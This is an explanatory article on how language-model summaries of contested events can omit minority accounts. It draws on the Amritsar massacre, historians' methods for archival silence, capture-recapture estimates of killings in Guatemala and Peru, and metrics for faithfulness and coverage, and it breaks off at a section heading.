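# Measuring which viewpoints survive when language models summarize contested histories

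## What it means for an account to be lost in a summary

Text summarization shortens one or more texts to the content that matters most for some reader or purpose. Researchers have worked on automating it since the 1950s, and large language models now summarize on request in email, office software and academic search. People also use them to summarize historical material. Sources on a war or a massacre often contradict one another, and a short text has no room for all of them, so the summary includes some versions of the event and leaves out others. A reader who never opens the sources can't tell what is missing.

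In November 2025, Edward Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's M365 Copilot to summarize the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a Greek king who debates a monk named Nagasena. Ross reports in *Loss by Omission*, published in The Digital Orientalist, that all three summaries left out the only woman who appears in the chapter on her own. In the 1890 translation on Sacred Texts, she asks Nagasena to teach her "the deeper things of the faith" and both of them reach insight. A summary could omit her even if every sentence in it were correct.

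### How texts get shorter

Many older systems worked by extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes the usual method, in which a program labels each source sentence 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it, then joins the kept sentences. An abstractive system writes new sentences, choosing each word based on the source and the words before it. Hybrid systems extract key passages and then write from those. Extraction is almost guaranteed to be faithful because it copies the source's sentences, but the result reads badly. In the survey's example, a news story about the high-wire walker Nik Wallenda, the extract never gives his first name because the selected sentences don't contain it. The abstractive version reads smoothly. Both omit his great-grandfather's death in a fall, which the human-written summary includes.

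Language models normally write abstractive summaries, which reword the sources, and this makes losses harder to see. An extract either includes a sentence or leaves it out, but an abstractive summary can keep only part of an account. It may replace a number with "many", or keep a claim but omit the people who made it. An account should therefore count as *surviving* only if someone who knows the sources would recognize it in the summary.

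Where an account can go missing also depends on what the model had to work from. In a *source-given summary* someone places the documents in front of the model. If an account is in the documents and absent from the text, the loss happened in between, and anyone with both can check. (Whoever picked the documents may of course have excluded it already.)

A *closed-book answer* comes from the model's memory, without documents or search. An account may be missing from such an answer because it was never in the training data, because it appeared there too rarely for the model to retain it, or because the model retained it but didn't produce it in response to a general question. A reader can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

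A *search-based answer* draws on documents that a search step has selected. An account may be lost because it is not online, because it ranks too low for the search to return it, or because the model receives it but writes nothing about it. Search results commonly disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictory information in language technology, cites a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. It also reports that models often favor retrieved passages that agree with what they learned in training. A model could therefore leave out an account that was rare in its training data even after the search has found it.

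These kinds of output can overlap. When Ross asked Copilot to summarize one web page, its answer listed 13 further sources, according to The Digital Orientalist. A user who believes they have a summary of the source they supplied may be reading something closer to a search-based answer.

### Accounts, and what makes one a minority

A *contested event* is a past event that sources or historians describe in incompatible ways or judge differently. An *account* is a version of what happened, why, or who was responsible, and it must be traceable to identifiable sources.

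The shooting at Amritsar, in British-ruled Punjab, fits both parts of the definition. On 13 April 1919, fifty soldiers under Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer fired 1,650 rounds into a peaceful crowd of up to 20,000 people in a square called the Jallianwala Bagh. The official inquiry under Lord Hunter put the number of dead at 379. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organization, ran a parallel inquiry that put the number closer to 1,500, according to 1914-1918-online's *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre*.

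A *minority account* is one with less support than its rival in a stated body of sources. The body of sources must be stated because the same account can be marginal in one and about level with its rival in another. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) classified the citations in three language editions' articles on the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia and Hungary fought in 1330. Citations supporting the Hungarian side made up 2.2% of the total in the Romanian edition, none in the English one and 25% in the Hungarian one, where they slightly outnumbered those supporting the Romanian side. A large number of citations also doesn't amount to strong support. Creanga and colleagues describe the Romanian article as building an "illusion of consensus" by repeating sources from a single tradition.

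Support for an account can also mean the number of people who agreed with it, which can differ from its support in written sources. For example, the members of Hunter's Disorders Inquiry Committee (1920) could not agree, so Hunter and four other British members signed a majority report, and the three Indian members, Jagat Narayan, Chimanlal Setalvad and Sultan Ahmed Khan, signed a minority report. The colonial government had appointed the committee, so the five-to-three split doesn't show how many people in Punjab agreed with the Indian members.

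The committee's evidence also had a gap. Congress declined to appear at the Lahore hearings because the government would not temporarily release the Punjab leaders it had imprisoned. Once they were free, Congress offered its evidence, but Hunter refused to reopen the hearings. Congress published the material itself, so the gap is only in the official record. But anyone who counted support in the official volumes alone would find the Congress account thin, however many people held it. Historians would call this an archival silence, a gap produced by what nobody recorded, kept or made findable. The victims are an extreme case. They far outnumbered the soldiers, and a century later most still had no name in the record, as The Week's *Jallianwala Bagh @100* (2019) notes.

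Specialists are another group to count, and they may disagree with the official record. Kim Wagner, a historian of the massacre, told The Week that 379 was as high as the British were willing to go, and his own estimate is 500 to 600. The claim that clearly more than 379 people died is absent from the official finding, central to the Congress account and respectable among historians. Nobody can say whether it is a "minority account" without first specifying the body of sources and what is being counted.

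Researchers who study opinion summaries have the same difficulty. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses *minority* in two senses. In one analysis it means participants who reported that their own view was a minority view, and in another it means opinions that a program flagged as outliers. The two groups may not contain the same people, because someone can feel outnumbered and still write a typical comment.

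### Four ways to fail

The simplest way for a summary to lose an account is *omission*, which means leaving it out. Omissions are hard to detect because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a missing fact leaves nothing in the output to verify. A checker can catch an invented claim by looking for it in the source, but to find an omission, the checker has to go through the source and decide what the summary should have included. An omission lowers *coverage*, the degree to which the content of the sources appears in the summary, but it can leave the summary with perfect *faithfulness*, the degree to which everything in it has support in the sources.

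*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hospital records, has the checker decide whether content belongs in the summary and whether it appears there. Only content that belongs and does not appear counts as an omission. The paper cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations, meaning statements without support in the record. In another evaluation it cites, 47% of emergency-department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The ratio of omissions to hallucinations thus varies even within medicine, and there is no reason to expect either result to hold for history. In history too, however, someone has to settle what belongs in a summary before anyone can count what is missing, and clinicians probably find that easier to settle than the descendants of two sides in a massacre would.

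A summary *distorts* an account when it includes the account but changes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which covers European Parliament debates, adopts Steen and Markert's earlier distinction between inclusion bias, where summaries systematically leave out certain groups, and hallucination bias, where they contain invented or misattributed content about members of a group. Softening an account also distorts it. The Indian members of Hunter's committee condemned martial law as a system of terror. A summary saying they "raised concerns about martial law" would mention them but lose most of what they meant.

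Distortion can be hard to establish without the original document. The Congress report, as quoted in The Week, held that "1,000 is by no means an exaggerated calculation", but the scholarly encyclopedia gives Congress's figure as nearer 1,500. A summary that uses the higher number may accurately reflect the encyclopedia while misrepresenting the report.

A summary creates *false consensus* when it tells one settled story although its sources disagree. Human writers can do this too. UK Parliament's *Hunter Committee Report*, a web page of a few sentences, gives "an estimated 379" dead and no other count. When Creanga and colleagues gave a model conflicting Romanian and Turkish claims about a fifteenth-century battle and asked only for a summary, the output often adopted one side's version. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) uses the term "spurious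 consensus" for a similar effect in summaries of conflicting scientific evidence.

False consensus and omission overlap, but they are separate failures. A summary can leave out the Congress figure and still mention that historians dispute the toll. It can also use both sides and invent an agreement between them, for example by averaging one source's 15,000 casualties with another's 1,500 and reporting 8,250, a figure neither source gives.

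*False balance* is the opposite error, in which a summary gives a discredited account the same standing as a supported one. According to Wagner, the British first put the Amritsar death toll at 294, then had to raise it after Congress and an Indian charity, the Sewa Samiti, went door to door. A summary with the phrase "estimates range from 294 to 1,500" presents 294 as a current estimate even though the British themselves gave it up.

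The 294 also shows why a minority account, which has few supporters, is different from a discredited one, which has been judged wrong on the evidence. An account can deserve that judgment even if a government backs it. A test that gave credit for every minority account in a summary, whatever its merits, would reward false balance, so whoever builds the test has to sort the accounts by evidence first and explain how they did it.

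### Disputes of fact and disputes of judgment

More evidence can narrow a dispute of fact. The Tribune reports that a research team at Guru Nanak Dev University in Amritsar added 57 dead to a corrected government list of 377, for a total of 434. If those additions are correct, 379 is too low, but a summary may still need to include it because it is the number Hunter's committee reached.

A list of names can't settle whether martial law in Punjab was justified. The majority of the Disorders Inquiry Committee thought it was, and the minority thought it was terror, although the Government of India noted with satisfaction that most of the committee's findings of fact were unanimous. People can agree on nearly everything that happened and still give incompatible accounts of it. In a dispute of this kind, an account survives only if the summary includes the judgment and says who made it. For a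 disputed death toll, the summary must give the rival figures and say who arrived at them, and ideally also say how well supported each figure is.

Facts and judgments are hard to separate because ordinary nouns can carry judgments. *The Control of India* (New Zealand Herald, 1920), a cabled news item on the two reports, uses "Amritsar riot" in its headline and "the Punjab rebellion" in its first sentence. Later writers call the same event a massacre. If a model copies the noun its sources use most often, its summary favors one side even before it covers any disputed claim.

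### Unequal omission

Every summary omits, so it proves little to find that one of them lacks a minority account. In Ross's test the woman was far from the only loss: ChatGPT's summary also lacked the past-life bond between the king and the monk, and Copilot's lacked most of the story. The claim worth testing is comparative. Do minority accounts go missing more often than other accounts of similar relevance, in summaries of the same length? In symbols, for accounts of relevance *r* in summaries of length *L*:

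gap(*r*, *L*) = P(a dominant account survives) − P(a minority account survives)

A gap above zero means that accounts are omitted unequally. The comparison has to hold length constant because the gap closes when summaries are so short that hardly any account survives, as at ten words, or so long that nearly all of them can, as at ten thousand. It also has to hold relevance constant because some minority accounts concern side issues that any competent summarizer would cut.

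Survival is also a weak test, because an account passes however little space it gets. The 168-word New Zealand Herald item includes both reports, but gives the majority four sentences and the minority one. There is no gap between them if we measure survival, but the minority gets only a fifth of the space, despite having three of the eight signatures. Neither measure is the correct one, so researchers have to state which they use.

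Relevance is harder to establish. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 13 models, up to GPT-4o, summarized technical papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words, on the assumption that the least important content should be dropped first as summaries get shorter. The models' priorities were almost identical from one run to the next, with an average correlation of 0.98, but they correlated only weakly with human experts' ratings, at 0.24. The experts' ratings were not a very reliable standard either, since they correlated with one another at 0.60 for meetings and at only 0.16 for astrophysics. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) similarly found that models' news summaries often centered on different events from those that human writers had emphasized.

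A model could be good at keeping unusual topics and still drop the less common account of a contested event. In the salience experiment, rare topics did not automatically vanish. Only 26% of the medical abstracts addressed adverse effects, for instance, but the topic still appeared regularly in the summaries of those that did. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* warns, however, that many systems rely on frequency and so favor majority views. Both can be true because they concern different frequencies. The experiment measured how many documents in a genre raise a question, whereas a minority account is a rare answer to a question that every source raises, and it competes for space with a more common answer.

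Evaluators can't use the summaries to decide which accounts are relevant, because the model's selection is what they are testing. People who know the event have to decide before they see any output, and for an event like Amritsar, the choice of people matters a great deal.

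## How historians find what the record leaves out

People who decide in advance what a summary of a contested event should contain usually rely on the surviving sources, which have archival silences. The Society of American Archivists uses this term for both missing and distorted documents, whether or not anyone intended the gap. A language model that summarizes such sources faithfully will repeat their gaps, and so will a historian who takes them at face value. Historians have therefore developed ways to look for what records lack. Most are ways of reading, but one is a calculation that estimates how many cases nobody recorded.

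### Where silences enter

Much of the writing on archival silence goes back to the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. In *Silencing the Past*, first published in 1995, Trouillot (2015) argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, make archives, make narratives, and decide in retrospect what was significant. A plantation ledger might record sugar but not what the workers said to one another. An archive keeps the ledger and throws out other papers. A historian then uses some of what the archive holds, and textbooks and anniversaries determine which of the resulting histories people remember.

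A document can survive and still be hard to find. Karin Wulf gives an example in Perspectives on History (2024). The John Carter Brown Library, which holds early printed works about the Americas, has books by the Mexican poet Sor Juana Inés de la Cruz and by Mary Wollstonecraft, but its catalog lists neither writer under "women authors". A reader who relied on that heading would underestimate how much of the library's collection is by women.

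Trouillot's main case is the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue overthrew slavery and colonial rule. One chapter is about Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a former slave who became a colonel and kept fighting the French in 1802 after several Black generals had joined them. One of those generals, Henry Christophe, later had him killed, became king, and built a palace called Sans-Souci near where the colonel was killed. The palace is better remembered than the colonel. The evidence for the colonel's story was already in Trouillot's sources, and he only had to arrange it differently.

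The silence around the revolution as a whole was harder to repair. Trouillot argues that it was "unthinkable as it happened", because few Europeans believed that enslaved Africans could plan a revolution, let alone win one. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre assured his wife in France that a revolt was impossible. Witnesses who thought like this played down the events as they recorded them, so historians inherited documents that already made the revolution look minor. Finding more facts doesn't help much here, and Trouillot offers none. He compares the assumptions of the time with later histories of the revolution and of the world to show the same dismissal in all of them.

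Columbus's first voyage is different again, because both sources and histories are plentiful. Here Trouillot finds something close to false consensus. People seem to agree that the voyage was important, but this agreement hides a long series of conflicts between groups that claimed Columbus for their own purposes.

Trouillot treats the four moments as conceptual tools and warns that they overlap in practice. They help a historian guess where an account disappeared and whether more searching could recover it, but not how many accounts disappeared.

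### Questions to ask of a record

A historian usually starts by asking who made a record, for whom, and why. During Peru's internal war of 1980 to 2000, for example, the International Committee of the Red Cross kept a list of missing people. According to *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), families supplied the names because they wanted their relatives found, and the list has no information about alleged perpetrators. That omission isn't evidence that the families didn't know who was responsible.

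Once historians know why a record was made, they can look for what its maker had to reveal to achieve that purpose. A slave owner who advertised for a runaway had to describe the person's scars, languages and trade, and sometimes name a relative who might be hiding them, to get the worker back. Wulf describes a modern version of this in Perspectives on History. Founders Online, a collection of the papers of early US presidents and their circle, exists because of those men, but researchers can search it for subjects that hardly interested the men. They can also search it for slavery, which interested the men a great deal, although the individual people they enslaved are marginal in the papers.

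Ann Stoler, a historian and anthropologist of the Dutch East Indies, thinks scholars often start looking for suppressed voices too soon. In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), she argues that they should first read colonial records to understand their logic, including what officials worried about, which categories they used, whose word they believed, and which mistakes they repeated. Dutch officials, for example, wrote at length about who counted as European and drew up plans that nobody carried out. Scholars might skip this material, but they need it to tell an unusual omission from a routine one. If a type of register never listed women, a particular woman's absence from it means very little.

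Historians next compare the record with other kinds of sources, which only works if the sources are independent. Two newspapers that copied the same police bulletin count as one source. The Romanian Wikipedia article on the Battle of Posada has the same weakness, because its many citations repeat one tradition.

The last step is to list who ought to appear in the record and then look for them. The list has to come from a different source, such as a census, a payroll or a ship's muster. Ball and colleagues did something similar for Ayacucho, the Peruvian department where the war killed the most people. They used the censuses of 1981 and 1993 to work out how many people the department had lost. The loss was greater than the 26,259 deaths they had estimated by another method, so they regarded that estimate as a reasonable lower limit. A population loss calculated from censuses can't by itself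 distinguish the dead from those who fled, or show who did the killing.

Knowing that someone is missing from the record also doesn't tell historians what that person would have said. The literary scholar and historian Saidiya Hartman makes this point in her essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008). In 1792 a London court tried a slave-ship captain, John Kimber, for murdering two girls on board the *Recovery*, and acquitted him. One of the girls appears in the trial records as Venus, in a few words about her illness and death. Hartman wants to tell her story but concludes that she can't, because the people who wrote about the girl had power over her, and no autobiography survives by any woman held captive on the Atlantic crossing. Hartman responds with what she calls "critical fabulation", in which she rearranges what the documents contain and imagines what might have happened, making clear throughout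 that she is imagining.

Hartman's claim about the limit of the archive doesn't depend on accepting invention in history, which one could object to however clearly the writer labels it. Venus left no account that can be traced to an identifiable source, and careful reading won't produce one. A historian can still report that she existed and that only her captors' side described her death.

### Three records of the killings in Guatemala

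Guatemala is a good case for comparing types of source because several groups recorded the same state violence for different reasons. In *Views to a Kill*, Davenport and Ball (2002) compared newspapers, human rights documents and eyewitness interviews covering 1977 to 1996. Each type of source emphasized different aspects of the repression, depending on the observer's objectives, the kind of event and the political situation at the time.

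The size of the differences is clearest in *State Violence in Guatemala*, a 1999 book by Patrick Ball, Paul Kobrak and Herbert Spirer, which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, HRDAG (2013), offers online. It uses the same three types of source, from a database that the Guatemalan research center CIIDH compiled. For 1982, the newspapers in the database reported 31 killings in rural areas, while the database as a whole has more than 18,000 rural victims.

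In the 1960s and for much of the 1970s, newspaper reports had roughly followed the balance between rural and urban killings. Coverage collapsed in September 1980, after seven journalists were murdered in July and August. General Efraín Ríos Montt, who took power in 1982, then banned news that might "cause confusion or panic or aggravate the situation". Although the decree was meant to suppress news, it is evidence that there was something to report. Censorship doesn't fully explain the gap in rural coverage, since papers still printed some accounts of killings in the capital. Their reporters also had few contacts in Maya communities, and the book suggests that their middle-class readers had little interest in what happened there.

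The newspapers reported fewer government killings under Ríos Montt than under less violent predecessors, so a historian who had only the newspapers would mistake the worst period for one of the calmest. Stoler's advice is useful here, because only someone who knew how the papers had covered the countryside before 1980 would find the later drop in reports suspicious.

The interviews and human rights documents captured the rural killings, but many of the interviews took place long after the events. A surviving witness might name one or two close relatives and estimate how many neighbors had died with them, so a whole village's deaths could enter the database as a number with hardly any names. Villagers also knew little about what had happened beyond their own area. As a result, only 13% of the 1982 victims in the database have names, the lowest share of the whole conflict. The unnamed victims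 are mostly rural and indigenous, and the named ones are disproportionately urban and white or Ladino (a Guatemalan term for people who are not indigenous). When the student leader Robin García disappeared in 1977, newspapers covered the case for days and 50,000 people walked in his funeral procession.

HRDAG's edition describes the database as incomplete, so even its count of 18,000 is a minimum. The count also depended on which organizations collected testimony and where they could travel. Another source would raise the count, but nobody could tell from the count alone how much was still missing.

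### Estimating what no list contains

If the sources are lists of individual cases, historians can use the overlap between them to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. The method comes from counting animals. A biologist tags some fish, puts them back in the lake, and later nets a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

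In an invented example, a human rights group lists 400 killings in a region and a church lists 300, with 60 names on both lists. The group has therefore found 60 of the church's 300 names, or 20%. If the church's list is a fair sample of all the killings, the group has found about 20% of the total. Since it found 400, the total is about 2,000.

The same reasoning in symbols starts from *N* killings in all, with *n*₁ on the first list, *n*₂ on the second and *m* on both. The chance that a killing is on the first list is *n*₁/*N*, and the chance that it is on the second is *n*₂/*N*. If the lists are independent, the chance that it is on both is the product of the two:

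*m*/*N* = (*n*₁/*N*) × (*n*₂/*N*), and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With the invented numbers, *N* = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. The two lists together document 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 killings, because the 60 shared names count only once. That leaves an estimated 1,360 that neither list contains.

The formula assumes that nobody appears twice on the same list and that the people comparing the lists recognize shared names. If they missed 10 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 2,400. Missed matches are a practical problem in Peru, where the same Quechua surname might appear as Curo, Kuro or Curi. Ball and colleagues had two teams match the Peruvian records separately, and the teams agreed on 94% of their decisions. The study used only records with a full name, because a partial name could match the wrong person. Matching by name would therefore leave out most of Guatemala's victims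 of 1982.

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 killings took place near a town and 1,000 in remote villages, and that both organizations found it easier to work near the town:

| | Killings | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the town | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 75 |
| Remote villages | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Whole region | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 80 |

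The lists are as long as before, but they now share 80 names because both tend to include the same easily documented cases. The formula gives 400 × 300 / 80 = 1,500, which is 500 too low. The estimate of undocumented killings, most of which took place in the villages, would therefore be 500 too low.

An analyst who knows about the town can fix this by *stratifying*, which means making a separate estimate for each area. The estimates are 300 × 250 / 75 = 1,000 near the town and 100 × 50 / 5 = 1,000 in the villages, which add up to the correct total of 2,000. Without stratifying, the formula can also overestimate. If the second organization had collected 50 names near the town and 250 in the villages, the lists would share only 40 names and the formula would give 3,000.

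With three or more lists, analysts can test for some of these patterns. Three lists produce seven visible combinations, such as on the first only, or on the first and second but not the third. A statistical model can then allow for pairs of lists that overlap more or less than chance would predict. More lists make the models more flexible, but there are still no data on cases that appear on no list, so analysts have to assume that the pattern among documented cases also holds among undocumented ones.

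### Who killed the most people in Peru?

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used this method for two of its best-known findings, and the dispute that followed shows how much its results can depend on assumptions. The war began in 1980, when the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path took up arms against the state. Before the commission reported in 2003, estimates of the death toll usually ranged from 23,000 to 35,000. Ball and colleagues, who did the commission's statistics, estimated 69,280, with a 95% confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552. They attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path, 30% to agents of the state, and 24% to others, including unidentified perpetrators.

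The shares were as surprising as the total, because the statistical correction changed which side had killed more people. After matching, the commission's lists had 11,564 deaths that sources attributed to the state and 9,243 that they attributed to Shining Path. The estimates, which included undocumented deaths, were 20,458 for the state and 31,331 for Shining Path.

Ball and colleagues had good reason to expect the lists to understate Shining Path's killings. Apart from the commission, the organizations that made lists had heard mainly from victims of the state and their families. They also concentrated on the state because it had signed human rights agreements. As a result, only 475 of the 9,243 documented Shining Path killings, about 5%, appeared on any list other than the commission's.

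But this also left very little overlap. In most of the 59 geographic strata, the analysts could not estimate Shining Path's killings directly. They estimated the killings by Shining Path and the state together, then subtracted an estimate of those by the state alone, so the result for Shining Path depended on the quality of both estimates.

#### Rendon's criticism and the reply

The economist Silvio Rendon had already revisited the commission's numbers in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012). In 2019 he criticized the subtraction in *Capturing Correctly*, published in the journal Research & Politics. He estimated Shining Path's killings directly in the nine strata that had enough data and extrapolated to the other 50. According to a summary by PoliSciData, his total was about 48,000 deaths, and he attributed a much larger share to the state. His main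 estimate for Shining Path was 18,341 deaths, compared with the commission's 31,331.

Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), who had both worked on the 2003 estimate, replied in *Reality and risk* that Rendon's figure for Shining Path was impossible. They added a list from a survey that a Peruvian ministry carried out between 2001 and 2006, which contained many Shining Path killings missing from the older lists. Combining the lists gave them more documented victims of Shining Path than Rendon had estimated in total. They also argued that his nine strata were unrepresentative. This objection is plausible, since places where several organizations had recorded Shining Path killings were probably better documented than usual.

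Rendon answered both points in a rejoinder. He pointed out that the nine strata held 44% of the observed Shining Path deaths and covered five of the country's seven regions, and that the new data came from a project its own authors called unfinished. He also noted that the new count of documented Shining Path victims, 17,687, was much closer to his figure of 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331.

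That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The 17,687 includes only victims whose records name Shining Path, whereas Rendon's 18,341 also allows for records that name no perpetrator. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) infers the missing perpetrators from similar records and counts 19,636 documented victims, which is more than Rendon's estimate of all victims, documented or not. His 95% confidence interval, from 15,637 to 21,045, includes 19,636, but about three-quarters of it lies below that number. Even if the true total were at the top of the interval, the lists would have documented 93% of the people Shining Path killed, which is hard to believe for a war in remote highlands.

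The argument depends on the matching, because the combined count would be too high if the analysts had missed many names that appear on both the new list and the old ones. HRDAG calculates that Rendon's lower estimate of 15,089, which leaves out the unlabeled records, would be possible only if there were 63% more matches than the analysts found. On the same page, HRDAG applies the two-list formula to the old and new data. The older lists have 10,634 Shining Path victims and the new one has 13,342, with 4,340 on both, so the formula gives 10,634 × 13,342 / 4,340, or about 32,691. HRDAG warns against relying on this number, because the lists aren't independent and some victims were easier to document than others, but it is much closer to the commission's estimate than to Rendon's.

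Rendon's criticism of the subtraction was stronger. Suppose the model for both perpetrators together predicts 40 deaths on one combination of lists, and the model for the state alone predicts 45. Subtraction then attributes minus five killings to Shining Path. Rendon found negative predictions in 26 strata and concluded that only one of the 58 strata he checked met the commission's own standards. He called on the analysts to retract their estimates. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020), in their *Supplemental Materials*, defend the subtraction as the better of two imperfect options. In simulations of Rendon's nine strata, it usually had smaller errors than his method when the true number of victims was well above the documented number. These results support the choice they made in 2003 with the data they had, but negative predictions still make no sense as counts of killings.

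#### A new estimate without the subtraction

In *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019) estimated Shining Path's killings directly instead of by subtraction. With the ministry's survey, they had seven lists and 34,962 distinct victims, which was enough for a direct estimate. Their model assumes that victims fall into hidden groups, each with its own chances of appearing on each list. It also assigns the unlabeled records to perpetrators in the same calculation. They ran the model under two sets of starting assumptions. The "conservative" set leans slightly toward the lists having caught more of the victims.

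| Estimate | Total deaths | By Shining Path | By the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendon | about 48,000 | 18,341 | a much larger share |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, conservative | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, diffuse | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

The figure for Shining Path is nearly the same in both versions, but the figure for the state is about 7,000 higher in the less conservative one. The probability that Shining Path killed more people than the state is close to 100% in the conservative version, which Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend, and 89.7% in the other. Under the less conservative version, it is therefore likely but not certain that Shining Path killed more people.

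Geography made an even bigger difference. When the analysts first ran a simpler version of the model without dividing the country into regions, they estimated a total of 80,562, with 33,840 for the state. Dividing the map into 12 regions cut the state's figure to 17,621. To avoid choosing boundaries that produced a result they liked, two of the three authors ran the later calculations while the third, who had not seen the results, decided how to subdivide the regions. This was a sensible precaution, but all three had worked on the 2003 study, so the new estimate is not an outside check on the old one.

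The national totals also hide regional differences. In 2003, Ball and colleagues could not establish that Shining Path had killed more people than the state in Ayacucho, and they found that the state had killed significantly more in Lima and neighboring Callao. The national figure therefore doesn't contradict a survivor from Ayacucho who blames the army above all. Both sides of the dispute also estimate far more deaths than the commission could document, so they are closer on this point than their language suggests. Even Rendon's total of about 48,000 is nearly twice the 24,692 documented deaths.

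## How coverage of viewpoints is scored

The statisticians who studied Peru's war had to estimate killings that no list contained. Scoring a summary of supplied documents should be easier, because the evaluator can look for each account in both the documents and the summary. Most automatic scores measure whether the documents support what the summary says, but not whether the summary leaves out accounts that the documents contain.

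### Checking the claims in a summary

To compute a faithfulness score, a program splits the summary into simple claims, tests each one against the sources, and reports the share that the sources support:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary

The testing step needs either an entailment model or a model judge. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text supports another. Given "Fifty soldiers fired 1,650 rounds into a peaceful crowd", it should assign a high probability to "Soldiers fired into a crowd" and a low one to "The crowd attacked the soldiers". A model judge does the same task from written instructions. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to reject the sentence when in doubt. The instructions don't cover anything the summary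 might have left out.

Current versions differ mainly in which models they use. In *MaxIM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite splits the text into claims, and GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.0 Flash checks them. *PrefixNLI* (2025) tests whole sentences with GPT-4.1 and MiniCheck, a small specialized entailment model. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which deals with sets of news articles, uses only entailment models. It acknowledges that its own system might score so well because the system filters its output with a related family of models.

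Older scores such as ROUGE counted the words a summary shared with one written by a person. *CHI* (2026) traces the development of scoring from these through AlignScore, whose training set had 4.7 million examples, to FActScore, which in 2023 established the practice of splitting a text into facts and verifying each one. It also argues that a single number hides the kind of error, since a summary with three wrong names scores the same as one with three wrong quantities.

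When sources contradict each other, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as support. If one document is enough, a summary can state as fact that 379 people died at Amritsar and get full marks, although other documents in the set give a number closer to 1,500. It could even state both numbers as fact in successive sentences, and both sentences would pass.

### Looking for what is missing

A summary's faithfulness score can fall when it adds an account, but not when it leaves one out. A one-sentence summary that gives Hunter's figure of 379 scores 1/1. Adding the Congress figure brings the score to 2/2 at best, or to 1/2 if the entailment model fails to find the supporting passage. Choosing summaries by faithfulness alone can therefore favor those with fewer accounts. *TrueBrief* (2026) guards against this by combining its faithfulness score with a separate completeness rating.

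Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, measured how little the two properties have to do with each other. Annotators marked the important passages in political opinion articles, and a model rewrote these as key points. The researchers then built 370 summaries from known mixtures of genuine key points and false ones, which they made by reversing a point or borrowing one from the other side. If an article has *K* key points and a summary contains *g* of them plus *b* false ones, then:

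coverage = *g* / *K*

faithfulness = *g* / (*g* + *b*)

MiniCheck's scores had a correlation of 0.578 with true faithfulness but only 0.099 with true coverage. A small judge model that rated coverage from 1 to 5 did much better, with a correlation of 0.707 with true coverage. But the summaries being scored differed by whole arguments, and each was supposed to represent only one side.

Model judges have more trouble detecting a missing fact than an added or altered one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of clinical notes, with a single error in one note of each pair. Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instruction or taking votes didn't make the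 judges usable. Having the model first list the facts in the consultation transcript and then check each one against the note helped, but the better of two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the good ones. Nobody has run this test on summaries of historical sources, where the percentages could be quite different, but there too an omission gives the judge no text to check.

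A completeness score starts from such a list. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from a news article and checks whether the summary supports each one:

completeness = source claims that the summary supports / all claims extracted from the source

The completeness score depends on how finely the extracting model divides the article. GPT-4o extracted 22.4 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b extracted 14.0, so a summary that supported ten claims from each list would score about 45% with GPT-4o and 71% with Gemma-27b. The score also doesn't show whose claims are missing. If 90% of the extracted claims belong to the dominant account, a summary can omit every other account and still score 90%.

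Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary contains a fact without searching the summary for it. They change the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and barely move if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with one of each pair lacking a chosen fact, the method distinguished complete from incomplete summaries with an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 (0.5 is guessing), against 0.640 for the best method that used only the text. But the score fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 once they corrected for the effect of harmless rewording, so much of the signal came from wording. The evaluator also has to choose the fact beforehand, though this is less of a drawback for contested events, where somebody has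 to list the accounts in advance anyway.

### Proportional representation

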